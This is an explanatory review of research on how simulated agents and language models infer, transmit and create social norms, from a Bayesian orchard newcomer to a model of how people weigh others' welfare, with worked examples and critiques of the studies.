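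Precision was much lower when the community had fewer norms. With one active norm, recall at the end was 0.57 and precision was 0.06. This looks like a collapse, but the number of false norms hardly changes with the size of the norm set:

| Active norms | Final recall | Final precision | False norms acquired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 12 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 11 |
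| 4 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 12 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.32 | 9 |

The newcomer learns around ten false norms whatever the community does, so its precision depends mostly on how many true norms there are. This suggests that most of the errors come from the orchard itself or the list of candidate norms. The best test would be a community with no norms. Oldenburg and Tan ran this condition, but precision and recall are both zero when there are no true norms, so these scores don't show how many false norms the newcomer learned.

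The newcomer learned four of the five norms well. Its average belief in the fifth, the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner, was only 0.4 after 300 steps. If the newcomer acquired the other four in every run, a recall of 0.83 would mean that it acquired this one in two of 13 runs.

### Where the errors came from

Oldenburg and Tan looked through individual runs and found two main sources of false norms.

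The mean-field approximation can mislead the newcomer when candidate rules overlap. Suppose that one rule forbids taking an apple with fewer than three others around it, and another forbids taking an apple with fewer than two. Ten times, the newcomer sees an agent pass up an apple, worth 1, with only one other apple around it. Either rule would explain this, so a learner that considered them together would conclude that at least one was very probably in force but be unsure which. Its belief in each would be about 50% if breaking both rules with one move carries the same penalty as breaking one, and about 76% if the penalties add up. The mean-field approximation evaluates each rule as though the other didn't exist, so it gives each a probability of 96%, and the newcomer adopts both.

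Statisticians call the missing step explaining away. Once one cause accounts for the evidence, a learner should lose some confidence in the alternatives, but a learner that judges each norm separately can't make this adjustment. As a compromise, Oldenburg and Tan suggest first working out beliefs about single norms and then combining them into beliefs about sets of norms.

The other source of mistaken norms is regularity in the environment. For example, the newcomer learned a ban on moving whenever the river was more than 55% dirty. Nobody followed such a rule, but the river never got that dirty because the community cleaned it regularly.

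Belief in this norm probably rose because the newcomer expects others to plan ahead. In the one-step example, a norm about a situation that never arises predicts the same behaviour as no norm, so belief in it would stay at 0.05. But agents who plan ahead would have a reason to keep the river clean if they had to stand still whenever it got filthy, so each cleaning could count as evidence for the ban on moving. Oldenburg and Tan call such cases "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions" and compare them with the way people read too much into what they observe.

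Some of the false norms matter more than others. A newcomer who never takes an apple with fewer than three others around it is unaffected by also believing the rule about fewer than two, because it already complies. But a false ban on moving when the river is filthy could do harm. If the river ever reached that state, the newcomer would be unable to walk over and clean it. The precision figures count both mistakes equally. Cranefield and colleagues avoided this by scoring which plans their observer would carry out, and a similar behavioural score would have been more informative here.

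The payment obligation failed for the opposite reason. To pay, the farmer has to chase the cleaner around the map, and often doesn't catch it in time. The newcomer assumes that agents who know a norm will usually comply with it, so it takes the missed payments as evidence that there is no such norm.

A learner could tell a hard duty from an absent one if it knew how often dutiful farmers fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a farmer with a duty to pay manages it in only four out of ten periods, and that a farmer without one would pay somebody in 5% of periods anyway. If the learner expects dutiful farmers to pay 90% of the time, each payment multiplies the odds that the duty exists by 18 and each missed payment divides them by 9.5, so after ten periods the odds have fallen by a factor of about 7. If it expects them to pay only 40% of the time, each payment multiplies the odds by 8 and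 each missed payment divides them by only about 1.6, so the same ten periods raise the odds about 260-fold. Oldenburg and Tan agree that more sophisticated learners should tell unintentional failure from the absence of a norm, as people do with duties that are difficult to fulfil.

### Three hundred steps against millions

Oldenburg and Tan contrast their newcomer's 300 steps with the millions of steps that model-free reinforcement learning needs to learn norms. A model-free learner tries actions, gets rewards or penalties, and gradually does more of what was rewarded, without predicting the consequences of its actions.

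Most of this gap comes from what the newcomer starts with. It has an accurate model of how the world works, including how apples regrow and rivers get dirty. It can work out what the others would do under any norm because it knows what they want and how they plan. It sees everything, and it knows that everyone follows the same norms. The correct norms are among its 68 candidates, so it only has to pick them out. A model-free learner may have to learn how to reach an apple before it can discover that some are off limits.

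The comparison is also indirect, because Oldenburg and Tan took the figure for model-free learning from earlier work and did not run a model-free agent in their own orchard. Watching three agents for 300 steps gives the newcomer 900 actions to learn from, which is still very few. But learning from them takes substantial computation, because the newcomer has to calculate how each agent would behave under each candidate norm. Oldenburg and Tan acknowledge this and suggest combining the two approaches, for example by using fast learned guesses or language models to propose norms for the Bayesian learner to check.

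Model-free learning also did badly in a separate test. *NormGym* trained a deep Q-network, a standard model-free system that estimates Q-values with a neural network, for a million steps on each norm, using two network designs. The agents finished the task without a violation in 8.0% and 12.7% of test episodes, and in 2.0% when the room layout was new. One design completed the task every time when there were no penalties for collisions or broken norms, so the task alone did not cause the failures.

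In *NormGym*, the language model GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44.0% of episodes when it had to infer the norm and in 90.7% when the experimenters told it the norm. Most of the difficulty in that benchmark therefore comes from inferring the norm. Oldenburg and Tan's newcomer has an easier inference problem because it chooses from a list of possible norms.

### Later work

The closest follow-up, *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare* (Li, Petruchik and colleagues, 2024), adapted the method to simulated doctors, using records from a vertigo clinic in Rostov-on-Don. The norms were two clinic protocols. One required every doctor to use three particular diagnostic tests, and the other required senior and assistant doctors to attend a teaching session every 31 time steps. Li and colleagues kept the separate beliefs and the Boltzmann rule, but they thought that agents in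 the original could learn pointless norms, which would be unacceptable in a hospital, and that beliefs moved in sudden jumps.

Li and colleagues changed the agents so that they try norms out and adjust their beliefs according to how well each one worked. They also smoothed out the changes in belief with techniques from neural network training. They report that the agents learned both protocols and did not come to believe strongly in any of the invalid norms.

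This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Each run combined the two real norms with six drawn from a pool of 30 invalid ones, so agents chose from eight candidates, while Oldenburg and Tan's newcomer had 68. The simulation also rewarded agents for following the real protocols and penalised them for breaking them, so an agent could find the real norms by trying them out and tracking its own rewards, without interpreting anyone else's behaviour. Smoothing is also a questionable fix, because a sudden jump is the right response to strong evidence, such as a horn sounding in the kitchen.

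*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes that AI agents could recognise norms much as the newcomer does, by looking for collective behaviour that individual desires don't explain. The orchard experiment suggests caution, because the newcomer mistakenly inferred a ban from a clean river, which is also the work of the whole community.

Other researchers have dropped the list of candidate norms. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) contrasts Oldenburg and Tan's explicit set of norms with its own agents, language models that propose norms in ordinary sentences and vote on them. These agents can express norms that a fixed list would leave out, but the correct norm is no longer guaranteed to be among the candidates.

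Language models also confuse habits with norms. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) had a newcomer join a group of language models discussing difficult exam questions. The group shared its reasoning only if the newcomer's messages followed a hidden rule, such as replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble". Otherwise the group answered "No response." A newcomer that only remembered earlier discussions mostly failed to learn the rules. Newcomers did better with an added component that inferred the rule and edited their messages to fit it.

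Wynn and colleagues then gave the group some habits unrelated to the rule, such as using certain odd words. The newcomers copied these too, and those that followed the real norm best also copied the most habits. Penalties for needless copying did not stop them. Components that paid attention to refusals copied somewhat less. According to Wynn and colleagues, children also imitate unnecessary actions, but because they infer a norm, and they do it less when another explanation is available.

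Wynn and colleagues conclude from this that learning norms requires a structural prior, a built-in assumption about what form norm-following takes. The orchard newcomer has a very strong one, since it considers only rules with a fixed logical form, yet it still wrongly inferred a ban from a clean river. So a structural prior may be necessary, but it does not stop a learner from mistaking regularities for norms.

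In *NormGym*, GPT-5.6 Sol did better at this. For the eight norms that it followed perfectly, the experimenters gave all the other agents an additional habit that carried no penalty. The model still scored 100% on six of the eight and never described the habit as the norm. This may be because the red marks in *NormGym* identify each violation, whereas a newcomer that is refused a reply learns only that something in its message was wrong.

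Oldenburg and Tan's newcomer gets no such signals. They suggest adding sanctions to the game, either as an action that any agent can take or as a norm that obliges agents to punish offenders. A sanction would give the newcomer evidence that a norm exists and a reason to comply with it.

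## How norms persist, spread and arise among learning agents

The newcomer in the orchard learned from three agents who knew the norms for certain and never left. Real communities lose their experienced members, and every norm was once new. Oldenburg and Tan also simulated these situations, in which agents learn from others who are still learning.

### When a set of norms is stable

In game theory, a group is in equilibrium when no agent would gain by changing its behaviour while the others kept to theirs. Oldenburg and Tan call this a normative equilibrium if the agents also share the same beliefs about the norms and nearly always comply with the norms they believe in. A set of norms is stable if the agents' shared beliefs settle on it.

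The requirement that beliefs match matters because agents can get along for a long time without sharing a norm. Suppose one farmer thinks nobody may take an apple with fewer than two others around it, and another thinks the minimum is three. Each obeys a rule, but they might never notice that their rules differ.

Stability also depends on how large a penalty agents attach to breaking norms. Agents multiply this penalty by their confidence in the norm, so a penalty of 2 deters an agent from taking a forbidden apple worth 1 only if the agent is more than 50% sure of the norm, while a penalty of 10 deters it above 10%. Oldenburg and Tan point out that a high enough penalty can guarantee stability once the agents believe in a set of norms with sufficient confidence. This applies to bad norms as well as good ones.

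### What the norms did for the orchard

To see whether norms made the community better off, Oldenburg and Tan compared two versions of the orchard. In one, the three experienced agents followed all five norms, and in the other they followed none. The fourth agent was a learner in both.

With the norms, the group's total reward kept rising steadily and few apple fields dried out. Without them, fields dried out quickly.

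Most of the gain seems to have come from cleaning the river, which lets more apples grow for everybody. Without a norm, an agent has little reason to clean, because everyone shares the benefit and it comes late. The ban on taking apples from sparse patches had little effect. Oldenburg and Tan suggest that this is because the apples it saves go uneaten.

This experiment is better evidence for the value of these norms than for the value of learning them, because the researchers chose the norms and three of the four agents followed them from the start. Comparing a newcomer that learns the norms with one that never does would have tested the value of learning.

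### Passing norms to the next generation

The next experiment had six agents, two in each role, with limited lifespans and staggered ages, so they died at different times. Whenever one died, a novice with the same role took its place, starting with a belief of 0.05 in each of the 68 candidate norms. Three experienced agents supplied the norms at the beginning. Every 10 steps, each agent drew a new set of norms to follow, picking each norm with a probability equal to the agent's belief in it.

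The ban on taking apples from sparse patches survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. But the community forgot all its obligations, which did not reliably persist even when agents lived for 600 steps. This surprised Oldenburg and Tan, because the newcomer in the earlier experiment had learned most of the obligations within 300 steps.

One of the two proposed explanations is a shortage of role models. The ban applies to everyone, so a novice can learn it from five others, but a novice cleaner has only one other cleaner to watch.

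The other is that agents drop duties halfway through. An agent that is walking to the river to clean it may draw a new set of norms that leaves cleaning out, and it then goes back to collecting apples. This hurts obligations much more than prohibitions, because a duty may take longer than one draw lasts:

| Belief in the norm | Share of the time the agent obeys a ban | Chance of finishing a duty that spans two draws | Chance if it spans three |
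|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| 70% | 70% | 49% | 34% |
| 40% | 40% | 16% | 6% |

The novice takes an abandoned duty as evidence that there is no duty, just as the newcomer misread the farmer's missed payments. It then believes less strongly in the duty and abandons it more often, so the next novice sees even less cleaning. Agents that finished any duty they had started would avoid this problem, but Oldenburg and Tan report no experiment that distinguishes between the two explanations.

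We can also expect forgetting for a more general reason. As *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) recounts, Griffiths and Kalish proved in 2007 that if each Bayesian learner in a chain learns from data that the previous one produced, the chain's beliefs converge to the learners' prior. In the orchard, that prior gives each norm a probability of 5%.

If a teacher who holds a norm passes it on 95% of the time, and learners start with a prior of 5%, the chance that a learner holds the norm three generations later is 86%. If teachers succeed only half the time, it is 15%. In both cases the chance eventually falls to the 5% prior, but better teaching delays the loss. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) proves, for a simple statistical model, that giving learners suitable amounts of data can keep the average belief along a chain of learners close to the first learner's.

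The theorem does not apply exactly to the orchard, since each novice watches several agents of different ages. Still, it suggests that the ban won't necessarily last indefinitely just because it survived a few generations.

People also lose complicated norms, but a short conversation can prevent this. In *Preservation and loss of algorithmic structure in experimental diffusion of joint-action norms*, Yu and Thompson (2026) had 1,348 people play a parking game in pairs. Each player picked one of six spots without seeing their partner's choice. Picking the same spot was expensive, and picking different spots of the same colour earned both players a discount. Before playing, each person learned a procedure invented by an earlier pair, then passed a test on it. Some pairs could chat for up to five minutes halfway through. The table shows how many pairs ended up using a procedure that one or both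 partners had learned.

| What the partners had learned | With a chat | Without a chat |
|---|---|---|
| The same procedure | 59% | 24% |
| Different procedures | 52% | 11% |

These participants had all passed the test, so a failure to learn cannot explain the losses. Without a chat, partners could not agree on a procedure or on who would take which role. The orchard agents cannot talk either. If a parent could tell its child "cleaners clean", that would solve much of their problem.

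Among the pairs that had learned different procedures and couldn't chat, the successful ones often switched to a simpler arrangement in which one player always got the better spot. The turn-taking procedure was especially likely to disappear, though it was the fairest.

### How new norms arise

In the last experiment, three learners, one in each role, started with no norms and a belief of 0.05 in each candidate norm. They drew new norms to follow every 15 steps for 300 steps. Even if their beliefs had never changed, together they would have tried each norm about three times in a run. The learners watched each other's trials and eventually agreed on some norms.

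Oldenburg and Tan track this agreement with two averages of the agents' beliefs. If two agents are 99% sure of a norm and the third is 1% sure, the ordinary average is 66%, but the geometric mean, the cube root of the three beliefs multiplied together, is only 21%. In the experiment, the ordinary average rose gradually, while the geometric mean rose sharply later, once the last doubters became convinced. However, the graph was bound to show a rise because it covers only the five leading norms among those whose final belief reached 0.95.

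An appendix lists the ten most common emergent norms. It gives their frequencies as percentages such as "0.61%", but these only make sense as shares of the 13 runs, since 8 out of 13 is 0.615. Read that way, the results are:

| Emergent norm | Runs out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Don't move when the river is more than 55% dirty | 8 |
| Don't move when the river is more than 60% dirty | 8 |
| Egalitarians must clean the river when it is more than 30% dirty | 8 |
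| Don't move while facing east | 6 |
| Don't take an apple with no others around it | 5 |
| Don't enter other agents' land | 4 |
| Don't take apples on other agents' land | 4 |
| Don't move while facing west | 4 |

The original list has ten rows because two of these norms appear twice, with a lower figure the second time.

Some of these norms, such as the duty to clean, could help the community. Others serve no purpose. Oldenburg and Tan call these "silly" norms, and think they arise because agents dislike breaking any norm they believe in, whatever its content. They expect that agents who thought more strategically about which norms to follow would develop better ones.

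The shared-norm assumption probably contributes too. Suppose the cleaner happens to draw the ban on moving while facing east, and obeys it. The farmer and the egalitarian haven't drawn it, so they move half the time when they face east. Using the simplified model from the previous section, with a forbidden move worth nothing, this is what each agent believes after each of them has had ten chances to move east:

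| Agent | What it saw | Belief in the ban (5% before) |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaner | Two agents moving half the time | 0.5% |
| Farmer | One agent never moving, one moving half the time | 41% |
| Egalitarian | One agent never moving, one moving half the time | 41% |

At the next draw, there is a 65% chance that at least one of the other two adopts the ban. By then, the cleaner has almost stopped believing in it. The ban may then die out, or the agents' trials of it may overlap for long enough to convince everyone. Each onlooker mistook another agent's trial for knowledge of a rule, though no agent ever knew of one.

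Some of the emergent norms may instead come from learners inferring rules that no one follows. The newcomer in the earlier experiment also learned a ban on moving when the river is more than 55% dirty, although the agents it learned from followed no such rule. To find out how many norms arise this way, Oldenburg and Tan could have run a group of learners that updated their beliefs but never acted on them. Any norm that still appeared could not have come from the agents copying each other's trials.

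### When belief makes a norm true

If a learner's assumptions about the world are right, the chance that Bayesian updating ever raises its belief in something from 5% to 95% is at most 1 in 19. Yet three norms emerged in 8 of the 13 runs, so at least one of the agents' assumptions must be wrong.

The agents may have misread the evidence, as the farmer does in the example, or their beliefs may have changed the facts. An agent in this model believes in a norm when it expects everybody to comply with it nearly all the time. If all three agents come to expect this and act accordingly, they are right, even if they were wrong at first. On this view, their mistake was to start with a prior of only 5%, because a group so ready to follow norms will have many of them.

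Oldenburg and Tan see this as a strength, and it is one for coordination. People who want to share a path need to expect the same rule, but which rule matters less. No rule would start if everyone waited for proof that it existed before following it.

Learning norms from others' compliance becomes a weakness when the rule is burdensome or when nobody wants it. Oldenburg and Tan cite work by Cristina Bicchieri and Yoshitaka Fukui on how ignorance of what others think can sustain unpopular norms. Their own agents could get stuck this way. Each might be better off without the ban on moving east, but they have no way to say so, and each one's compliance convinces the others that the ban holds.

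The model also leaves out Bicchieri's distinction between empirical expectations, about what others do, and normative expectations, about what people ought to do. That distinction would help to detect this. An orchard agent's belief in a norm is a belief about what others do, and the penalty for breaking the norm automatically makes it something the agent ought to follow.

Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, separately measured beliefs about typical and acceptable behaviour in groups of small language models. Twelve agents played 20 rounds of a game in which each chose how much of 10 units to put into a shared pot. After every round, each agent privately reported what it thought others typically gave and what it thought was socially acceptable to give. The agents came to agree on both, but more closely on what others gave. Over the last three rounds, in groups that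 could talk and choose partners, reports of typical behaviour varied by about 0.13 units and reports of acceptable behaviour by about 0.37.

Agents who were asked the questions also gave between 0.58 and 1.39 units more, depending on the model, than agents who were never asked. They saw their own earlier answers when they made their next choice. Being prompted to think about a norm apparently strengthened cooperation, much as the orchard agents create norms by looking for them.

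In other groups of language models, the pressure to agree comes from rewards. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeatedly paired agents at random within groups of 24. Both agents gained points if they named the same letter and lost points if they didn't. The agents didn't know they belonged to a group, but the whole group settled on one letter, within 15 rounds for three of the four models. In one newer test of the same kind of game, *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), a model failed to reach agreement in one of its three runs.

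An arbitrary letter is useful in this game because agreeing on it pays. Agreeing not to move east earns the orchard agents nothing.

Ashery and colleagues also found that some letters became the convention more often than others, even when individual agents showed no initial preference. The bias came from how agents reacted to their early successes and failures. In the orchard, bans on moving east and west both reached the top ten, while bans on moving north and south did not. With only 13 runs, this could be due to chance or a similar hidden bias.

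Announcing a norm publicly keeps agents from mistaking an experiment for a rule. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, groups of language models shared a stock that could run out, in runs of at most 50 rounds. Groups that initially favoured selfish norms, but voted on a group norm that everyone then saw, lasted 38 rounds on average. Groups that could learn from more successful members but not vote averaged 18 rounds across all starting conditions, and groups that could do neither averaged 16. Voting did not help every model, though. Groups of GPT-4o agents with voting alone lasted only 17 rounds.

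### Doing without punishment

Oldenburg and Tan deliberately left out punishment to focus on how agents learn what the norms are. They argue that learning to care about norms matters less for machines, because designers can often build in the motive to follow them. This works if one designer controls all the agents. But in the open systems that Cranefield and colleagues had in mind, an agent without that motive might join, take whatever apples it liked, and weaken the other agents' belief in the ban.

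The simplified model gives a rough idea of how many persistent violators a norm can survive. Suppose a learner watches three others, each of whom has the chance to take a forbidden apple worth 1. If two refuse and one takes it, the learner's odds that the ban exists rise by a factor of 2.4. If one refuses and two take it, the odds fall to 0.87 times their previous value. So belief in the ban can survive if one of the three keeps taking apples, but not if two do.

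Observed tipping points vary much more. Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used a different letter to groups that had already agreed on one. These agents had to make up between 2% and 67% of the group to convert it, depending on the model and the letter. In one case, the group switched without any such agents.

Punishment can sustain a norm among agents that don't value it for its own sake. *The Role of Social Learning* tested this with simple rule-based agents that copied neighbours with higher payoffs. When the researchers stopped punishment after 15 rounds, cooperation collapsed faster and the shared stock ran out sooner.

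But punishment would not necessarily remove the useless norms. In a system by Vinitsky and colleagues, agents learn to punish whatever others already disapprove of, and *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) notes that this could also produce arbitrary norms. The paper suggests letting groups compete, so that only norms that make a group better off survive. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) studies a related process in which agents compare norms and adopt those with higher payoffs. Either process would work against a ban on moving east that lowered payoffs, since belief alone would no longer sustain it, but a useless norm that didn't lower payoffs could still persist.

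Pointless norms might help groups survive. In simulations in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018), groups with many pointless, easy-to-follow rules were less likely to collapse when members wrongly came to doubt that others would punish violations. Such rules give members more chances to see whether the group enforces its rules. Oldenburg and Tan mention this work as a reason not to dismiss their own silly norms. But nobody punishes anyone in their orchard, so obeying a pointless ban cannot reassure others that anyone would enforce an important one.

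## Inferring how people weigh one another's welfare

Some societies consider a manager corrupt for hiring a brother instead of a stranger, while others think hiring the stranger wrongs the family. Children learn their society's answer with little instruction, and Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues model how a learner could infer it from other people's choices.

This learner estimates weights, which can take any value from 0 to 1, whereas each norm in the orchard was either in force or not. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues define a moral theory as the weights that someone places on a few general principles, such as caring for kin, and these weights determine how much that person values everyone else. They acknowledge that this definition covers only one part of morality.

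### A utility function that includes other people

The model starts with $R_i(s)$, the welfare that person $i$ gets from outcome $s$. Welfare can include pleasure, knowledge, liberty or anything else that is good for a person, and the model measures it all on one scale. A selfish person's utility is just their own welfare, so $U^0_i(s)=R_i(s)$. Someone who cares about others has a utility built from everyone's selfish utilities:

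$$U^1_i(s)=(1-\gamma_i)\,U^0_i(s)+\gamma_i\sum_{j\neq i}\alpha_{i,j}\,U^0_j(s)$$

Here $\gamma_i$ is how much person $i$ cares about others in general. At 0 they care only about themselves, and at 1 they ignore their own welfare. $\alpha_{i,j}$ is how much $i$ cares about person $j$ in particular.

The definition is recursive, so at the next level a person values the utilities that other people have after taking others into account. The simulations use only the first level.

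### Six principles

A learner could try to estimate every $\alpha_{i,j}$ separately. But 20 people have 380 of these weights between them, and knowing them all would not help with a 21st person. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues instead assume that how much people value each other depends on six kinds of relationship:

| Principle | When it applies | Can the learner see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Self | To oneself | Yes |
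| Kin | The two people are related | Yes |
| Group | They belong to the same group, such as a nation or religion | Yes |
| Everyone | Always | Yes |
| Direct reciprocity | They have a cooperative relationship, as friends or neighbours do | No |
| Indirect reciprocity | Both belong to a wider cooperative community, such as friends of friends | No |

Each relationship is either present or absent, and it is always mutual. Direct reciprocity is not transitive, since a friend's friend is not necessarily your friend. Indirect reciprocity links every member of the cooperative community to every other member.

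Person $i$ places a weight $w_i^p$ on each principle $p$. The weight on a particular person is the sum of the weights on all the principles that apply to them:

$$\alpha_{i,j}=\phi_{i,j}+\sum_{p} w_i^p\, f^p(i,j)$$

$f^p(i,j)$ is 1 if the relationship holds between $i$ and $j$, and 0 otherwise. The term $\phi_{i,j}$ covers attachments that the principles do not explain, such as a child's love for a caregiver. It matters when learners set their own values, but it is zero in the examples below. $\gamma_i$ equals 1 minus the weight on self.

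The six weights add up to 1, so each person has only five independent weights, and 20 people have 100. After inferring that someone puts a high weight on kin, the learner can also predict how that person would treat a cousin who was not in the data.

### Helping a relative or an outsider

Suppose Ana puts a weight of 0.5 on herself, 0.3 on kin, 0.1 on her group and 0.1 on everyone. She can give up 4 so that someone else gains 16, or do nothing, which is worth 0 to her.

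If the other person is a relative in her group, three principles apply, so the weight on that person is 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.5. Helping is worth 0.5 × (−4) + 0.5 × 0.5 × 16 = +2. If the other person is an outsider, only the weight on everyone applies, and helping is worth 0.5 × (−4) + 0.5 × 0.1 × 16 = −1.2.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues use the Boltzmann choice rule with $\beta = 5$. Ana therefore helps the relative with probability $1/(1+e^{-10})$, or over 99.99%, and the outsider with probability $1/(1+e^{6})$, or about 0.25%.

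An observer who does not know Ana's weights considers four possibilities. The table shows how likely Ana is to help under each one.

| Weights | Relative in the group | Unrelated group member | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family first (Ana): 0.5 self, 0.3 kin, 0.1 group, 0.1 everyone | over 99.9% | 12% | 0.25% |
| Group-minded: 0.5 self, 0.4 group, 0.1 everyone | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 0.25% |
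| Impartial: 0.5 self, 0.5 everyone | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Self-centred: 0.9 self, 0.1 everyone | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

If Ana helps her relative, the observer can rule out the self-centred weights but learns nothing about which of the other three she has. The odds of family-first over impartial weights rise by a factor of about 22,000 if she refuses to help the outsider, and fall by a factor of about 400 if she helps. To tell family-first from group-minded weights, the observer needs to see how she treats an unrelated member of her group.

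These factors are large partly because the table has only four rows. If the weights can take any value, each choice mainly sets an upper or lower limit on a weight. Ana values her relative's welfare at half of her own, an unrelated group member's at a fifth and an outsider's at a tenth. Whether she gives up 4 so that someone else gets 16 only shows if she values that person's welfare at more or less than a quarter of her own. To distinguish a fifth from a tenth, the observer needs to see offers with other ratios between the two amounts.

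The formula also discounts other people twice, once through $\gamma$ and once through the principles. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe a $\gamma$ of 0.5 as weighing one's own utility equally with other people's. But at that value, the principles alone can make Ana value another person at most half as much as herself, which is how much she values her relative. To value one other person as much as herself, she would have to lower the weight on herself to about 0.38 and put all the rest on principles that apply to that person.

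The size of the stakes matters too, because the Boltzmann rule depends on differences in utility. If Ana could pay 0.4 to give 1.6, she would help the relative only 73% of the time and the outsider 35% of the time. Helping the outsider would then favour impartial weights by only 2 to 1. In the simulations, the amounts average 10 or more, so people rarely act against their preferences. Someone with Ana's weights would do so in about one in 20 decisions about whether to help.

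Selfishness and narrow loyalties can look the same in decisions like these, since both lead people to refuse outsiders. The simulations therefore include a second type of decision, in which the actor gives welfare to one of two other people without losing or gaining any. Suppose Ana can give 10 to her relative or 16 to an outsider. She would almost certainly choose the relative, and an impartial person would almost certainly choose the outsider. A self-centred person, who barely cares about either, would choose the outsider 57% of the time.

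Higher levels of the recursion can change the answer. Suppose Ana's relative cares about the outsider as much as Ana cares about the relative, and these are the only three people involved. At the second level, Ana also values her relative's pleasure at seeing the outsider do well. With $\gamma$ still at 0.5, helping the outsider is worth +0.54 to Ana, and she helps 94% of the time. If the relative cares about the outsider no more than Ana does, Ana helps only 21% of the time.

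### Learning a group's typical weights

The learner's prior is hierarchical. It assumes that each person's weights vary around a norm for their group:

$$W_i\sim \text{Normal}(W^{g}_{\text{norm}},\Sigma^{g})$$

Here $W_i$ is the person's full set of weights, $W^g_{\text{norm}}$ is the group's average, and $\Sigma^g$ is how much members vary around it. After this step, the model rescales the weights so that they are positive and add up to 1. The learner does not know the group's average, so it infers that average along with each member's weights. Kemp and colleagues' learner similarly inferred the makeup of each bag of marbles along with that of the stack the bags came from.

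For example, suppose a learner thinks that members of a group typically value outsiders' welfare at about 0.3 of their own, give or take 0.2, and that individuals differ from the group's average by about 0.1. It then gets good estimates for ten members, and these average 0.1. The learner now expects an eleventh member to be at about 0.1, without having observed that person.

The learner can also misjudge people who are unusual for their group. Suppose the eleventh member makes a few choices which, taken alone, would suggest a value of 0.3, give or take 0.2. The learner combines this with the group norm and estimates 0.15. If 0.3 is correct, the learner will need many more choices to get close to it. The estimate rises to 0.26 once the person's own choices narrow the value to within 0.05.

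How closely individuals' weights match the group norm depends on $\Sigma^g$. In the simulations, every weight had a standard deviation of 1 around the norm before rescaling, but Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues do not say how they made the weights positive. If they exponentiated them, which is a common method, then the weights of two principles that are equal in the group norm would differ by more than a factor of four in about a third of its members, so the norm would only loosely predict any one person's weights.

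Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues are committed to some kind of hierarchy, but not to this particular one. They mention that a learner could instead assume that all groups share one norm, or that groups' norms vary around a universal pattern. In the second case, all groups might value kin highly but differ in how much they value the group.

### Relationships the learner cannot see

The learner knows who is related to whom and who belongs to which group. It has to infer friendships and membership of the cooperative community from behaviour, so it needs a prior for each.

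For the cooperative community, the prior gives each person a 50% chance of belonging. For direct reciprocity, the prior should make friendships rare. As printed in the paper, it is:

$$P(f^{\text{d-recip}})=\prod_{i}\prod_{j\neq i}\lambda\exp\big(\lambda f^{\text{d-recip}}(i,j)\big)$$

In this formula, $f$ is 1 when a friendship exists and 0 when it doesn't, so each friendship makes the whole pattern more probable, and a larger $\lambda$ makes friendships more common. But the text below the formula says that the prior favours few friendships and that a higher $\lambda$ makes them less likely.

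The text is right, but the formula is missing a minus sign in the exponent. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues took the prior from *Discovering Structure by Learning Sparse Graphs* (Lake and Tenenbaum, 2010), which models how people learn which animals or cities go together. The exponent is negative in that paper, and Lake and Tenenbaum explain that a larger parameter gives sparser graphs. The error also appears in *Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence* (Kleiman-Weiner, 2018), a doctoral thesis that reprints the model.

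The sign greatly changes how many friendships the learner initially expects. In the simulations $\lambda$ is 1, and the product counts each pair twice, once in each direction. With the minus sign, any two people have a 12% chance of being friends, so the learner expects about 23 friendships among the 190 possible pairs. With the formula as printed, it would expect 167. Everything Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues write about the results fits the version with the minus sign.

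A single act can reveal a friendship even when the prior probability of one is low. Suppose Ben's weights are 0.5 on himself, 0.3 on direct reciprocity, 0.1 on his group and 0.1 on everyone, and he gives up 4 so that an outsider gets 16. The probability of this act is 0.25% if the two are not friends and 99.75% if they are. Observing it raises the odds that they are friends about 400-fold, which takes the probability of friendship from 12% to 98%.

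This works only because the learner already knows Ben's weights. A learner that did not know them could decide that Ben values everyone highly and has no special tie to this outsider. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues point out that a person who helps a few members of another group may be impartial, or may strongly favour their own group but have a few friends outside it. They add that the person may not know which is true of them, and may cite those friends as proof of having no prejudice.

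### The simulation

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the inference on a simulated society of 20 agents in two equal groups. Each agent had one relative and a few reciprocal relationships. The agents had finished learning their values.

For each decision about whether to help, the simulation drew two new amounts, $A$ and $B$, from an exponential distribution with a mean of 10. The actor could do nothing or give up $A$ so that someone else gained $A+B$. In Ana's choice, $A$ is 4 and $B$ is 12. Because no two decisions had the same amounts, the learner could not just copy what it had seen.

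Under these distributions, someone who values another person at a fraction $r$ of their own welfare, and makes no mistakes, will help in a fraction $r$ of these decisions. Ana would therefore help her relative half the time, an unrelated group member a fifth of the time and an outsider a tenth of the time.

The learner saw 500, 1,000 or 2,000 decisions, most of them by two agents that it counted as kin and by others in its own group. The thesis gives the number it saw from each agent, which works out as follows:

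| Decisions seen in total | By each of the two kin | By each of eight other group members | By each of ten outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 112 | 27 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 229 | 53 | 12 |
| 2,000 | 441 | 108 | 26 |

The learner quickly found accurate weights for its kin and its own group, but remained unsure about the outsiders. It also quickly learned who belonged to the cooperative community, but was slower to identify friendships and made more mistakes about them. This makes sense because there are only 20 memberships to learn, and anything a member does with any other agent can be evidence of its membership, whereas there are 190 possible friendships, and evidence about one pair is little help in learning about the others.

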